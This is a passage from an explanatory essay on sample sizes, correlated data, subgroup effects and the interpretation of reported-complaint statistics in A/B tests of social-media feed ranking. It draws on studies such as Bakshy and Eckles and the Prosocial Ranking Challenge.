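For rare events, the rule requires about 16 ÷ 0.02² = 40,000 complaints in each group to detect a 2% relative change. Detecting a 1% change requires four times as many, or 160,000.

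The calculation assumes that impressions are independent, but those from one user are not. Someone in a bad mood may report ten posts in a row, and some people report far more than others in any mood. Ten complaints from one person therefore provide less information than one complaint from each of ten people. If every user contributes m impressions, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two impressions from the same user, the required sample grows by a factor of:

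1 + (m - 1) × ρ

With 200 impressions per user and a correlation of only 0.01 between impressions from the same user (illustrative numbers), the design effect is almost three. The test would therefore need about 120 million impressions in each group, or 600,000 users instead of 200,000.

According to *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023), analysts still seem to use the standard formulas almost everywhere, which makes their tests too small. If they also ignore the correlation within each user's data when they analyse the results, they will find effects that aren't there. The simplest safeguard is to calculate one complaint total for each user and compare users rather than impressions.

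Test results are less certain when many complaints concern the same item. Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, used Facebook data to simulate experiments in which the treatment had no average effect, then checked how often different methods wrongly found one. They warn that results can be quite uncertain even with millions of people, because many observations involve the same user or the same advertisement. In a test with 40,000 complaints per group, a 2% difference is only 800 complaints, which a single inflammatory post could produce if one group's feed happened to show it more. When a change affects some items more than others, Bakshy and Eckles find that analysts may need to resample both users and items to estimate the uncertainty properly.

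Even a large enough test misses some effects, such as harm to a stranger whose home address appears in the feed. Creators also have little reason to change what they post while only a small share of their audience sees the new feed.

### Why wellbeing rarely moves

Surveys of general wellbeing have shown little or no effect from changes to platforms, though they might seem the most direct way to find out whether people are better off. Cunningham and colleagues report that even significant ranking changes have typically moved such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its switch to "meaningful social interactions" and found no difference in general wellbeing between people who had the change and a group that had gone six months without it. Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social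 comparison by 2% but had no effect on wellbeing.

We would expect small effects, because wellbeing depends on health, work, money and other people, and a ranking change alters only part of what someone sees on one of the several apps they may use. Narrower questions are more promising, so an operator trying to reduce harassment should ask users about harassment. One platform at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said it could reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers, but found it hard to raise their general wellbeing.

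*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, an experiment run around the 2024 US presidential election, found the same thing more recently. It assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives, for up to six months. It reports that the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations and had no effect on wellbeing. People's ratings of their recent experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations. Two of the alternatives drove this drop, one that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. An operator who judged those two feeds by users' displeasure would have rejected both, even though the news feed did the most to reduce hostility.

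The researchers chose ten outcomes in advance, and three changed significantly. With ten independent outcomes and no real effects, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one appeared significant at the 5% level. The change in hostility only just met that standard, so it is less certain than the paper's headline suggests, although two earlier experiments found similar effects.

A result of "no significant effect" limits how large the average effect is likely to be. If the estimate is zero with a standard error of 0.02 standard deviations, the true average effect probably lies between -0.04 and 0.04. That rules out a large average effect over the period of the test, but not a small one. By the rule above, detecting a change of 0.05 standard deviations takes 6,400 answers in each group, and detecting one of 0.01 takes 160,000.

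The test also doesn't show that the platform has no effect on wellbeing, because both groups used the platform and only their feeds differed. It doesn't measure the effects of publishers adapting to a new ranking, or harm that takes years to develop. Cunningham and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about society as a whole from these experiments.

### Looking for harm in subgroups

The average effect on wellbeing can be close to zero because nothing happened, or because only a few people were badly affected. Suppose a new feed lowers the wellbeing of 5% of users by 0.2 standard deviations and leaves everyone else unchanged. The average falls by only 0.01 standard deviations, which most tests would miss, but on a platform with 100 million users, five million people would be worse off.

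If the operator knows which 5% of users to look at, the effect is much easier to find. Detecting a change of 0.2 takes about 400 people from the subgroup on each side. A random sample of 8,000 users would contain that many, whereas detecting the average effect takes 160,000.

The operator should name the subgroups before seeing the results, because testing a hundred of them at the 5% level would produce about five significant differences by chance. Age, country and how heavily people use the platform are sensible first choices, since several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they often see large differences between such groups. Other platforms had found that most changes affect different groups in similar proportions. Even a proportional change can affect people by different amounts. A 10% rise in diet videos means one extra video a week for someone who sees ten a week and ten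 extra for someone who sees a hundred.

### How to read "reports fell 2%"

Suppose a company announces that its new feed reduced reports by 2%. Readers need to know whether this means total reports or reports per impression. If people send as many reports as before but stay long enough to see 2% more posts, reports per impression will fall by about 2% even though nobody has had a better experience. Readers also need the underlying rate to judge the size of the change. At one report per 1,000 impressions, a 2% fall means 20 fewer reports per million impressions.

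The next thing to check is whether the company changed the reporting tool, because small design changes can affect the number of reports by much more than 2%. In Mozilla's experiment, volunteers who saw the extra button sent about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own controls. People varied so much that this difference wasn't statistically significant, but when Mozilla left out those who had sent more than 50 pieces of feedback, the figures were 50 and 23 and the difference was clear. A comparison of reports before and after a launch is therefore unreliable if the button moved in between. In a randomised test, both groups should have the same reporting tools.

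Reports will also fall if the people who send most of them leave, or if they stay but decide that reporting is pointless. One of Mozilla's volunteers reported videos as misleading or spam, only to see them back the next day. An analyst can check for the first problem by comparing how many people left each group and how often they had reported things before the test began. Random surveys can help detect the second, because they reach people who have stopped reporting.

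The last check is to find a measure that the system wasn't trained to improve. Google's live test does fairly well on these checks. It compared randomised groups, which presumably had the same buttons, and dismissals fell as well as dislikes. The number of viewers fell by only 0.14%. If the people who left had watched as much as everyone else, they would have to have disliked videos at about 18 times the average rate for their departure alone to explain the fall in dislikes. The test is good evidence that people saw fewer videos they didn't want, but not that harm fell.

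Only a measure of harm can show whether harm has fallen, and it will usually be too imprecise to confirm a change of 2%. If 1% of impressions are harmful, reviewers would need to judge nearly four million impressions from each group to detect a 2% fall. With 100,000 from each, the margin of error would be about 9% in either direction, so harm could have risen noticeably while reports fell. An operator can instead keep a holdout group on the old system while it launches a year's changes to everyone else, then audit both groups at the end. Twenty changes that each reduced harm by 2% would together reduce it by about a third, which an audit of 100,000 impressions per group would easily detect.
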